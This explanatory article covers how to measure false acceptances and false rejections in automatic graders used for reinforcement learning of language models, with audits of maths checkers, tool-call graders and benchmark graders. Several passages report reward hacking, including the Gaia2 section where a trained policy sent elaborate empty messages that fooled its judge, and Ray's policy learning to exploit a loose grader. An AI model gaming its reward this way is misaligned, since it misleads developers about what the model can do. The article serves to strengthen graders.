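# Testing reward functions for false acceptance and false rejection

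## What an automatic grader can get wrong, and how to test it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later stages of training an open language model. Earlier recipes scored text with a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function. For school arithmetic problems, the function extracted the final number from the model's text, compared it with the answer key, and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise.

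The policy is the model being trained. Each of its attempts is a completion, which may be an answer, a patch to a program, a tool call, a proof or the final state of a machine. The grader, which much of the literature calls a verifier, is the program or model that turns a completion into a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare a completion with. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Execution-based graders run the completion, for example by running a program against unit tests or a proof through the proof checker Lean. Model-based graders use a language model to judge the completion.

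### From grades to training

A widely used algorithm for turning grades into changes in the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed. The standard method before it trained an extra model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the average reward of a group of completions as the yardstick. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the policy produced 16 completions for each question. Every completion in a group receives an "advantage":

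advantage of completion *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a completion more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 completions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted completion gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one gets about −0.6. If only one of the 16 earns a reward, its advantage is about +3.9, the largest value the formula can give in a group of that size. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group.

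This arithmetic does not account for grader errors. If the policy cannot yet solve a question and the grader wrongly accepts one completion while rejecting fifteen others, the accepted completion receives the strongest possible reinforcement.

DeepSeek graded its reasoning tasks with simple rules. It compared final answers for maths and checked code with a compiler and test cases. It did not use neural reward models for this part of the training because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Rules can also be wrong, and their mistakes are easier to overlook because people can mistake a rule for a fact about the task.

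### Two errors and their rates

A grader can reward a completion that does not do the task (a lenient error, or false acceptance) or withhold reward from one that does (a strict error, or false rejection). Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found both in ordinary maths checkers. One checker accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. Another accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which is 1 for an answer of that size.

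Gupta and Joshi map four points in the training loop where such errors can enter: the reference may be wrong or incomplete, the step that extracts the answer may be faulty, the check itself may have a weakness, or the policy may have access that lets it alter the grader or its surroundings.

To define the rates, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes A = 1 when the grader accepts a completion and T = 1 when the completion really does the task. Then:

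- false-acceptance rate = P(A = 1 | T = 0) = wrong completions accepted ÷ all wrong completions
- false-rejection rate = P(A = 0 | T = 1) = right completions rejected ÷ all right completions

Neither figure is the share of rewards that go to wrong work. That share also depends on how often the policy succeeds, and on hard tasks the difference is large. Take a policy that solves 5% of its attempts and a grader that errs 10% of the time in each direction. Out of 1,000 attempts:

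| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right completions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong completions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The grader rightly rewards 4.5% of attempts and wrongly rewards 9.5%, so about 68% of the rewards go to wrong work. The apparent success rate is 14%, nearly three times the true one. Writing *s* for the policy's success rate, *a* for the false-acceptance rate and *b* for the false-rejection rate, the general formula is:

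share of rewards going to wrong work = (1 − *s*)*a* ÷ [(1 − *s*)*a* + *s*(1 − *b*)]

Eliminating false rejections in the example would lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong only to about 66%. Lowering it to 10% would require a false-acceptance rate of roughly half a percent. The original grader would reach 10% if the policy solved half of its attempts. A false-acceptance rate that is harmless on easy tasks can therefore be ruinous on hard ones, which are the tasks people most want to train on.

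Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, graded programs from a small model with the public tests that accompany programming problems. On TACO, a collection of hard problems, the tests caught 87.9% of the wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the programs they accepted were wrong. On another collection, CodeContests, similar tests caught 91.3% of the wrong programs, and only 20.7% of the accepted ones were wrong. The tests were about equally good at catching wrong programs, so the gap came mainly from the model's success rate, which these figures imply was about 6% on TACO and 25% on CodeContests.

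Training can still succeed when most rewards are wrong. In the worked example, a right completion has a 90% chance of reward and a wrong one has a 10% chance. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors multiply the learning signal by the difference between these two probabilities, which is 0.8 here. But Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that errors can stall or wreck training if they follow a pattern the policy can learn to trigger.

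### Near-misses and alternative valid completions

To estimate the two rates, a tester needs probes, which are completions whose correct verdict is already known. The tester runs the grader on each probe and checks whether the grader's verdict matches the known one.

One way to test whether a grader wrongly accepts bad completions is to give it near-misses, which are wrong completions made to resemble right ones as closely as possible. Ray's near-misses included maths answers that contradict themselves, tool calls with all the required fields but a wrong value in one of them, and programs that pass the visible tests but fail on less obvious inputs. Plain nonsense is a poor test because nearly any grader rejects it.

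Testing a grader with near-misses has a precedent in mutation testing, which goes back to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. To check how good a test suite is, a tester plants a small fault in a working program, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another, and runs the suite on the altered program, or "mutant". The share of planted faults that the suite detects is its mutation score. The method relies on a conjecture called the coupling effect, that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. Testing a grader with near-misses relies on a similar assumption, but it is less safe here because training rewards whatever the grader accepts, and the policy can produce wrong answers that are not small edits of a right one.

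Equivalent mutants are a known problem in mutation testing. These are planted changes that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so no test can detect them and they must be excluded from the count. A near-miss answer that happens to be correct causes the same problem when testing a grader, because the grader correctly accepts it but the tester records a false acceptance.

The other kind of probe, an alternative valid completion, tests for strict errors. It does the task but differs from the reference in form or method, such as an equivalent fraction, a different algorithm, or a proof by another route. The closest precedent is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, devised for programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Confirming that a path is the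 shortest is hard, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from B to A must be as long as the one from A to B. The tester can therefore run the program both ways and compare the lengths. A mismatch proves the program is faulty, even if nobody knows the true length. Xin applies the same idea to graders. If a rewrite leaves the meaning of a correct answer unchanged, the grader's verdict should not change.

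A useful test needs both right completions and near-misses. A grader that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, so it would get a perfect score on a set made up only of near-misses. Ray's main probe sets contained only wrong completions (500 for tool calls and 100 for code, per random seed), so they could not measure false rejections. Ray therefore reports a rate as not applicable, rather than zero, when there are no cases to calculate it from. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, because a grader that crashes on every near-miss would otherwise appear to have rejected them all.

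### Where the right verdict comes from

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right verdict on each probe. Software engineers call a procedure that tells correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term from 1978, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the test-oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define two properties of an oracle by comparing it with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. Lenient errors violate soundness, and strict errors violate completeness. Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that the ground truth is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

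A grader is a test oracle, so anyone testing it needs another way to determine whether its verdicts are correct. This is the oracle problem again, and in practice testers have four ways of addressing it.

**Construction.** The tester starts from a correct answer and makes a change that provably keeps or alters its meaning. The change determines the label, so Xin could collect 307,420 verdicts without asking anyone to judge an answer. Even when the meaning is provably unchanged, whether a grader should accept an answer with its unit attached, or one inside a LaTeX box, depends on which formats the grader is meant to handle, and Xin concedes that drawing this line was a judgement call. Real completions also contain these changes in different proportions from those the tester chose, so an error rate measured this way may be far from the rate during training.

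**Execution against a reference solution.** The tester runs the completion and the task author's own solution on the same inputs and compares the results. This suits code, where two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. But the two programs can agree on every input tested and still differ on others. The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report defects in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. The tester also has to compare what the programs do rather than how they are written. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) describes 962 rewrites of input files for physics simulations, all of which preserved the original's meaning. A baseline method that compared each file with its reference object by object, without running anything, flagged 742 of them as different. It passed only the 220 that just reordered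 blocks.

Where no proof or trustworthy reference exists, a tester can run **a stricter second grader** beside the first and treat its verdict as the truth. Completions that the first accepts and the second rejects become suspected false acceptances. Ray relies heavily on this comparison but acknowledges that the strict grader is only a proxy for correctness and proves nothing. In one trial, an open-source maths checker accepted 10 of 60 supposedly wrong completions. All ten contained the right value in ordinary prose, without the explicit final answer that Ray's stricter rules required. A second checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer formats and handled only 76% of all the completions, compared with 90% for the first. Some of its apparent accuracy may come from recognising fewer forms of answer.

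The same weakness appears with code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared a weak test suite with a hardened one. Of the reward that the weak suite gave to programs the hardened suite rejected, only about half went to programs with real bugs. A tester who trusted the hardened suite would have estimated the wrongly given reward at about twice its actual amount.

**Human judgement.** Barr and colleagues call people the final source of oracle information when automatic methods fall short. People can recognise a valid solution that no rule anticipated, but *A Survey on Test Oracles* also describes them as "error-prone, slow, and very expensive". Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Because of the cost, people usually judge only a sample. *Self-Supervised Scaling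 of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a grader of command-line science tasks on 1,200 probes with labels fixed in advance. Two annotators then judged 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or the grader's verdicts. Checking one source of labels against another is probably the best defence available, since labels set by construction and labels from human judgement tend to be wrong for different reasons.

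### Grader errors and specification errors

In that audit of 1,200 probes, the grader disagreed with the preset labels nine times: three false acceptances and six false rejections. Two of the false acceptances were outputs of simulated circuits. The testers had shifted values by one unit and labelled the results invalid, but the shifted values were still within the grader's relative tolerance.

Whether the grader erred in those two cases depends on whether the task allowed small deviations. If the task required exact values, the grader was too lenient, and a tighter comparison would fix it. If the task allowed small deviations, the grader was right and the labels were too strict. If the task allowed them but its designer wanted exact values, there is also a specification error, which would remain even if the grader applied the stated task perfectly.

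Which grades count as errors depends on the designer's aims. Gupta and Joshi point out that treating the correctness of the final answer as the target is a choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance, even though every answer checker will pass it.

The two faults also need different remedies. In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi review, language-model judges graded completions against a rubric, a written list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the completions did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Better judging had addressed the grader errors but not the faults in the rubric.

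Probes have this limit because their labels do. A rewrite that preserves the meaning of the reference answer, a run against the reference solution, and a stricter reading of the same instructions all take the stated task as given. A grader can therefore agree with the labels from all three sources even when the task asks for the wrong thing. Only the fourth source, human judgement, can draw on expectations that nobody wrote down, and only if the judges know what the designer wanted and are allowed to set the written criteria aside.

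## Maths answer checkers tested with rewritten answers

A maths checker has to find the answer in a completion before judging it. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source checker, does this in three steps.

1. **Extract.** It searches the text for patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches more than once, it tries the last match first.
2. **Normalise.** It tidies up units, spacing and faulty LaTeX (the markup that mathematicians use for formulas). It then turns the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.
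3. **Compare.** It compares the expression with the reference answer as text, then as a number to a set precision, and then by simplifying the difference between the two to see whether it is zero.

A right answer can fail at any of these steps. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes replacing the older checker behind the company's public ranking of open models with Math-Verify. The old checker expected a fixed closing sentence, so it missed a boxed 5 in a sentence with different wording. It could not convert "100%" into a number, and it did not treat 0.333333 as equal to 1/3. When Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the average score on a set of hard problems rose by 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put their answers in a box.

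*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the effects of extraction and comparison. It applies three checkers to the same 4,000 completions, written by the small open model Qwen3-8B for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| How the checker finds the answer | How it compares | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A line that starts with "Answer:" | Text | 18.55% |
| The same line, or else a box | Text | 78.15% |
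| Math-Verify's own extraction | Algebra | 96.35% |

Looking inside boxes added 59.6 points. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2, mainly because it could match pairs such as √8 and 2√2.

Training can change these figures without changing the model's mathematical ability. After training Qwen3-8B for 100 steps to write shorter completions, its accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first checker but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. The shorter completions more often ended in an "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify could not extract some of those answers. Also searching for such lines recovered 3.23 of the 3.35 points lost.

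### Rewrites with a known verdict

Comparing checkers shows that they disagree, but not which one is right. Xin's September 2026 audit avoids this problem by building answers whose correct verdict is certain.

Let *g* be a reference answer and *T* a change that preserves its mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop. The checker receives *T*(*g*) as the answer and *g* as the reference, so any rejection is a strict error. This holds even if *g* is the wrong solution to the original problem, because the checker only has to decide whether the two answers match. For the same reason, the method cannot detect mistakes in the answer key.

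Xin's near-misses, such as a reference number with 1 added to it, test for lenient errors in the same way.

Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from three collections of maths problems: GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit applied 43 transformations, in 14 groups, and ran the results through four checkers:

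- Math-Verify set to look for LaTeX
- Math-Verify set to look for plain expressions, such as 1/2
- a string normaliser descended from the DeepSeekMath code, which tidies both answers and compares them as text
- a "cascade", which tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance, then SymPy

Each of the 307,420 checks ran in its own process with a limit of five seconds.

### Contracts and coverage

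Xin made a table, called the contract matrix, of the groups of rewrites each checker is supposed to handle. Rejections outside a checker's contract appear in the results but do not count as errors.

The checkers differed widely on formats that had no settled contract. The LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain setting 8.0% and the string normaliser none. The LaTeX setting also accepted every answer in scientific notation, while the other two accepted none.

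Contracts can also be strict on purpose. By default, Hugging Face's Math-Verify rejects an inequality when the reference answer is the equivalent interval, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn a reward by repeating the question. Hugging Face also advises turning off the repair of some faulty LaTeX when the checker is used for rewards, so that the policy learns to write valid formulas. A rewrite test would count a rejection under either rule as an error unless the contract allowed that rejection.

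Because Xin counted crashes separately from rejections, the audit also gives each checker's coverage, which is the share of inputs on which it returns any verdict:

coverage = (acceptances + rejections) ÷ all inputs

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted every one of those. All of its failures were inputs it could not parse, including all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. If the training code gives no reward after a crash, a crash affects the policy in the same way as a rejection. Engineers need to distinguish the two because the cascade needs a better parser, while the other three checkers need better rules for deciding which answers are equal.

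### How often the checkers rejected equivalent answers

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites covered by their contracts. Each contract covers a different set of rewrites, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. The last column below gives acceptance over all 31,266 rewrites, calculated from the audit's rejection rates.

| Checker | Rewrites in its contract | Accepted within contract | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
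|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

On the common set the spread is still about 45 points, but the string normaliser no longer leads. It had scored well partly because its contract excluded sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. It also loses the lead when Xin leaves out the generated answers. The string normaliser then accepts 87.8% of the rewrites in its contract and the cascade accepts 88.3%, while the plain setting of Math-Verify remains last at 57.5%.

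The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Nearly half of those disagreements involved forms that the plain setting isn't meant to handle. The audit's figures imply that the settings disagreed on about 36% of the 22,953 rewrites that both should handle. Neither setting was always stricter, since the plain one accepted roughly 1,800 rewrites that the LaTeX one rejected.

These results may not describe Math-Verify as most people run it. Xin calls the LaTeX setting the library's default, but Hugging Face's documentation lists both settings together as the default and recommends that combination for reading completions. The audit did not test the combination, but its results still show that naming Math-Verify without its settings does not give readers enough information to reproduce a score.

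Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of within-contract failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. Even a line break after a fraction could get the fraction rejected. Xin concludes that the main problem is careless text handling, which is easy to fix, rather than the difficulty of parsing mathematical grammar.

However, the shares depend partly on the mix of probes. Half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, and only 2% changed the notation of a set. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the set rewrites, so the two kinds were about equally likely to fail. The string normaliser rejected only 4.4% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites but 35.1% of rewritten square roots. Stray full stops are probably still the first thing to fix, since they can follow any kind of answer.

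### The tolerance error

The audit also found a lenient error that depends on the size of the answer. The cascade's numerical step accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

When the reference answer is 1,000, the permitted difference is 0.1, so the cascade rejects 1,001. At 10,000 the permitted difference is 1, and at a million an answer could be wrong by 100 and still pass.

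Xin tried 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The cascade accepted all 206 whose reference answer was at least 10,000 and none of the 1,081 whose reference answer was smaller. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's false-acceptance rate on these probes, 16.0%, is therefore just the share of large answers in the sample. For this kind of mistake, the rate would be zero on problems with small answers and could be close to 100% on counting problems with large ones.

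This error would be hard for a policy to exploit, because its answer would first have to be within one part in 10,000 of the right one. Faulty extraction can make a checker accept much cruder mistakes. One loose checker in Ray's tests accepted 83% of wrong completions, many of them because the reference number appeared somewhere before a different final answer.

### Strict errors on real completions

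The false-rejection rate with real completions could be lower than the rate in the audit, because real completions may contain far fewer stray full stops than the probes did. Xin calls the audit a lower bound because real completions also differ from the reference in other ways, but that reason does not establish a lower bound.

The best-known figure from real completions comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer about 250,000 maths problems four times each, then collected the 226,000 completions that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models judged these again, and the team counted a rejection as an error only if both models considered the answer right. By this measure, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were errors. The team reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and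 found one mistake.

The paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of the model's responses, but the figure is the share of rejected responses that were right, which is not the false-rejection rate. The 87,000 errors were less than 9% of the roughly one million completions. If the checker correctly accepted every completion outside the 226,000, the false-rejection rate would be 87,000 ÷ (87,000 + 774,000), or about 10%. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because some of those 774,000 completions were wrong or had no boxed answer.

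Other measurements on maths problems are similar. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on questions from four maths training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the answers right or wrong, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each checker's recall (the share of right answers it accepted) for completions from a strong 32-billion-parameter model. The last column covers a set of general science questions.

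| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The false-rejection rate is 1 minus recall, so these checkers rejected 5% to 22% of right answers on the maths sets and 42% to 65% on the science questions. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. In one example, the reference answer was π/4 and the completion gave the same angle as 45°.

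*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a much worse result for Math-Verify, which agreed with the true labels on only 10 of 168 cases (5.95%). Random guessing would do better on yes-or-no labels, so the collection probably consists mostly of cases that rules get wrong. The result is evidence that such cases exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

The precision of the three rule-based checkers, meaning the share of accepted answers that were right, was about 0.99 or higher on the maths sets. But precision depends on how often the model answers correctly, so a figure measured on a strong model may not hold for a weak one. Suppose a model solves 80% of its questions, and a checker with a recall of 0.93 has a precision of 0.99. That checker accepts nearly 4% of wrong answers. If it graded a model that solved only 5% of its questions, about 43% of the rewards would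 go to wrong answers.

### TinyV's second opinion

Xu and colleagues also measured how false rejections affect training. On 5,000 hard questions, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of completions on average. Early in training, it marked no completion as correct for half of the questions, compared with 35% for the language-model judges. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group with no accepted completion, so the checker was discarding useful questions that were among the hardest the policy could solve.

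The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference. For example, a checker rejected the answer "odd" when the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting were the second most common cause, and differences in notation were the third, as when one answer is written as an interval and the other as an inequality.

Some of the listed cases are debatable, such as the answer 85.71 where the reference is 600/7. The cascade in Xin's audit would accept it because the two values differ by only 0.005%, but with the same tolerance it also accepts 10,001 where the reference is 10,000. Whether 85.71 should be rewarded depends on whether the task asked for an exact value.

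The team's remedy, TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that checks only the completions the rule-based checker has rejected, and can reverse the rejection. The team fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half of them right answers and half wrong. Using it added about 6% to the training time.

To test TinyV, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 questions chosen because they had led to false rejections. On HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 questions that the team also selected as prone to false rejection, TinyV raised accuracy from 58.6% to 68.7% for one model and from 62.7% to 69.1% for the other. On the three other benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points on average by adding a small general-purpose language model in the same way, although a version they fine-tuned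 for checking answers ended up rewarding gibberish.

A second check of this kind can only add acceptances, so it can correct false rejections but cannot remove false acceptances, and it may introduce more of them. The method's value depends heavily on how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

Suppose TinyV accepts 2% of the wrong answers it checks. Out of 1,000 rejected completions like those in the 226,000, about 385 would be right and 615 wrong, so TinyV could recover up to 385 right answers while accepting about 12 wrong ones. Now suppose a policy solves 5% of its attempts, and a rule-based checker rejects 10% of right answers and every wrong one. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker would reject 5 right completions and 950 wrong ones. TinyV could then recover at most 5 right answers and would accept 19 wrong ones.

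## Checkers of tool calls and output files tested with altered reference answers

A maths answer is usually a single value, but an agent (a model that acts through software) produces work with many parts, and a grader can overlook any of them. The agent acts by writing tool calls, which are short messages, usually in the JSON data format, that name a function and supply its arguments. A call to schedule a meeting can name the right function, fill in every field and still give the wrong day. To check whether a grader detects such errors, a tester can change one part of a correct tool call, sequence of actions, spreadsheet or table of scientific results.

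### Adding checks to a tool-call grader

Ray wrote pairs of small graders, one strict and one loose, for maths answers, tool calls and Python functions. Ray gave the loose graders faults that programmers easily introduce. Over ten runs with different random samples, the strict graders accepted no wrong answers, while the loose ones accepted 87% of the wrong tool calls, 56% of the wrong programs and, as mentioned earlier, 83% of the wrong maths answers.

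The loose tool-call grader checked only that the required fields were present. Ray added checks one at a time and counted how many of 500 wrong calls still passed.

| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Argument values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
| The completion is one JSON object and nothing else | 0 |

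Checking argument values removed 187 false acceptances, three times as many as any other added check. However, the number each check removed depends on the mix of probes. Ray used eight kinds of alteration, and an eighth of 500 is 62.5, so most of the checks seem to have eliminated one kind each, while the check on values eliminated three. A policy's own mistakes are unlikely to divide so evenly. Some of the alterations are wrong only under a strict contract. A designer may want to accept a correct call surrounded by prose if the application can extract it.

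The order in which checks are added also affects how many false acceptances each one removes. In Ray's maths grader, requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then removed none, and stricter number parsing removed the remaining 28. The contradiction check might have removed many if Ray had added it first.

If removing a check changes no verdicts, the check may be redundant, or the probes may be too weak to show what it does. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests the probes by deleting one check from a benchmark's grader and seeing whether the verdict on any probe changes. The probes are altered versions of good work. For customer-service tasks, the paper drops the last change that an agent's run made to the database. For command-line tasks, it corrupts one output file left by the reference solution. By this standard,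 Ray's wrong answers did not test the contradiction check, since all of them would still be rejected without it.

### How quickly a search finds the faults

Ray also measured how many tries a simple search needs to find a wrong completion that the loose grader accepts. The search drew on a fixed pool of completion templates, and its only feedback was the rewards. It succeeded within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four tries in every trial. It never succeeded against the strict graders.

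The speed reflects the graders' leniency more than the quality of the search. If a grader accepts 87% of a pool of wrong calls, two random picks will include an accepted one about 98% of the time. A policy that rarely produces such calls would need far more attempts to find one the grader accepts.

Ray then used reinforcement learning to train a very simple policy, which had one adjustable preference per template and came to favor templates that earned a reward. After training with the loose tool-call grader, the policy earned a reward on every attempt, but the strict grader accepted only 18% of its completions. After training with the strict grader, that grader accepted 92%. The pool therefore contained correct calls that the policy could have learned to prefer, but the loose grader rewarded many wrong ones equally. Ray did not train a neural network, so these figures do not predict how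 often a language model would learn to exploit such faults.

### Narrow graders and graders that read nothing

To go beyond graders with planted faults, Ray ran some of the probes through three existing open-source tools.

| Tool | Wrong completions accepted | Right completions rejected | All completions accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50% | 90% |
| SymPy-based checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40% | 76% |
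| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | No right completions | 0% | 0% |

Ray describes the difference between the two maths checkers as a trade-off, in which the SymPy-based checker makes fewer false acceptances but accepts a narrower range of formats. The narrower range caused no false rejections in this test, as both checkers accepted all 40 right answers. It would do so only if the probes included right answers in formats that the SymPy-based checker cannot read.

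The jsonschema tool, which checks whether a JSON object has the required structure, had no false acceptances because it could not parse any of the 80 strings that Ray gave it. Its false-acceptance score is therefore the same as that of a tool that examines every call and correctly rejects it. The coverage of 0% shows the difference. A single valid tool call among the probes would also have shown it, because jsonschema would presumably have failed on that call too.

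### Perfect scores on familiar probes

The main limit of Ray's study is that Ray chose the kinds of alteration, labelled the altered answers as wrong, and wrote the strict graders to check for those same faults. The graders' zero false acceptances therefore show only that the checks work on the cases Ray generated.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* reports an audit of science tasks in which the grader's perfect score did not hold on new probes. The team first used altered outputs to tune the grader, which then made no errors on 7,065 valid outputs and 28,808 invalid ones. The team then froze the grader's settings and made the 1,200 new probes described earlier. The grader made nine errors on these, six of them false rejections.

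All six false rejections were of three-dimensional shapes. The new set had only 24 valid shapes, so the false-rejection rate for shapes was 25%. The tuning probes had included shapes with their triangles listed in a different order, but the new shapes divided the same surface into different triangles. The overall false-rejection rate was much lower, at 1.5% (6 of 400), because most of the valid probes were tables and other structured data, on which the grader made no false rejections.

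Ray's figures also do not estimate how often tool-call graders in actual use err. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the graders of several public benchmarks with human verdicts and found disagreements on 11 of 112 customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench Retail (9.8%), 40 of 200 tasks in BFCL v4 (20%) and 30.5% of tasks in LiveMCPBench. These disagreements include both false acceptances and false rejections, so they are not comparable with Ray's false-acceptance rates. In some BFCL tasks, the grader failed an agent that had done what the user wanted because it required an exact match with the simulator's expected state.

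### Gaia2 and the loophole found in training

Many tasks need a series of tool calls, and a grader then has to decide which differences between two series matter. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, built a benchmark in which agents run errands on a simulated phone with 12 apps. The grader ignores actions that only read information. It compares the actions that change something, such as sending an email, with a minimal list written by human annotators:

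1. The agent must have used the same tools as the list, the same number of times.
2. Each action on the list must match one of the agent's. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.
3. If one action depends on another, the agent must have done them in that order.
4. If the task sets a time, the agent must act within a window around it.

This design assumes that only one set of changes solves each task. An agent that sends the right message through a messaging app other than the expected one fails. That is a false rejection unless the task made clear which app to use, so the number of false rejections depends heavily on how precisely the annotators wrote the tasks.

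Froger and colleagues tested the grader by altering the annotators' actions in ways known to either keep a run valid or make it invalid, then checking that its verdicts matched. They found these tests useful for fast development but warned that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that altered runs may not resemble a real agent's. They therefore also compared the grader's verdicts with human labels on 450 real runs.

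| | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Language model judging the whole run | 72% | 53% | 83% |

These figures imply that roughly a third of the runs succeeded. The language model alone must then have accepted about a third of the failed runs, while Gaia2's grader accepted fewer than 1% of them. The grader also uses a language model, and its accuracy depends on which one. The team wrote the prompts for Llama 3.3 70B. When Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced it, recall fell to 89%, so the false-rejection rate roughly doubled.

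An early version of the grader had a loophole in search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user. A policy trained with that version learned to send elaborate messages that contained no useful answer but confused the grader's language model into accepting them. The team stopped this in later training runs by adding a general check on message style.

Froger and colleagues do not say whether they tested that early version with altered actions before training began, so the episode shows what such tests are likely to miss, not that they missed it here. A tester who starts with a correct message and changes a name or a date will never produce the kind of text the policy discovered. The 450 labelled runs are also unlikely to contain it if they came from models that had never trained against this grader. A precision of 99% on such runs may not hold for a policy that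 has trained against the grader.

### One wrong number in a finished document

Graders of office documents often add up points for many separate items, which is another way they can miss a serious error. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such graders at the data company Scale AI. The company had used coding models to write 603 graders, all of which gave full marks to the reference answer. For 38 tasks, the team then corrupted the document's most important number, an error that would make it useless in practice.

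None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but reduced the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the number was one item among many.

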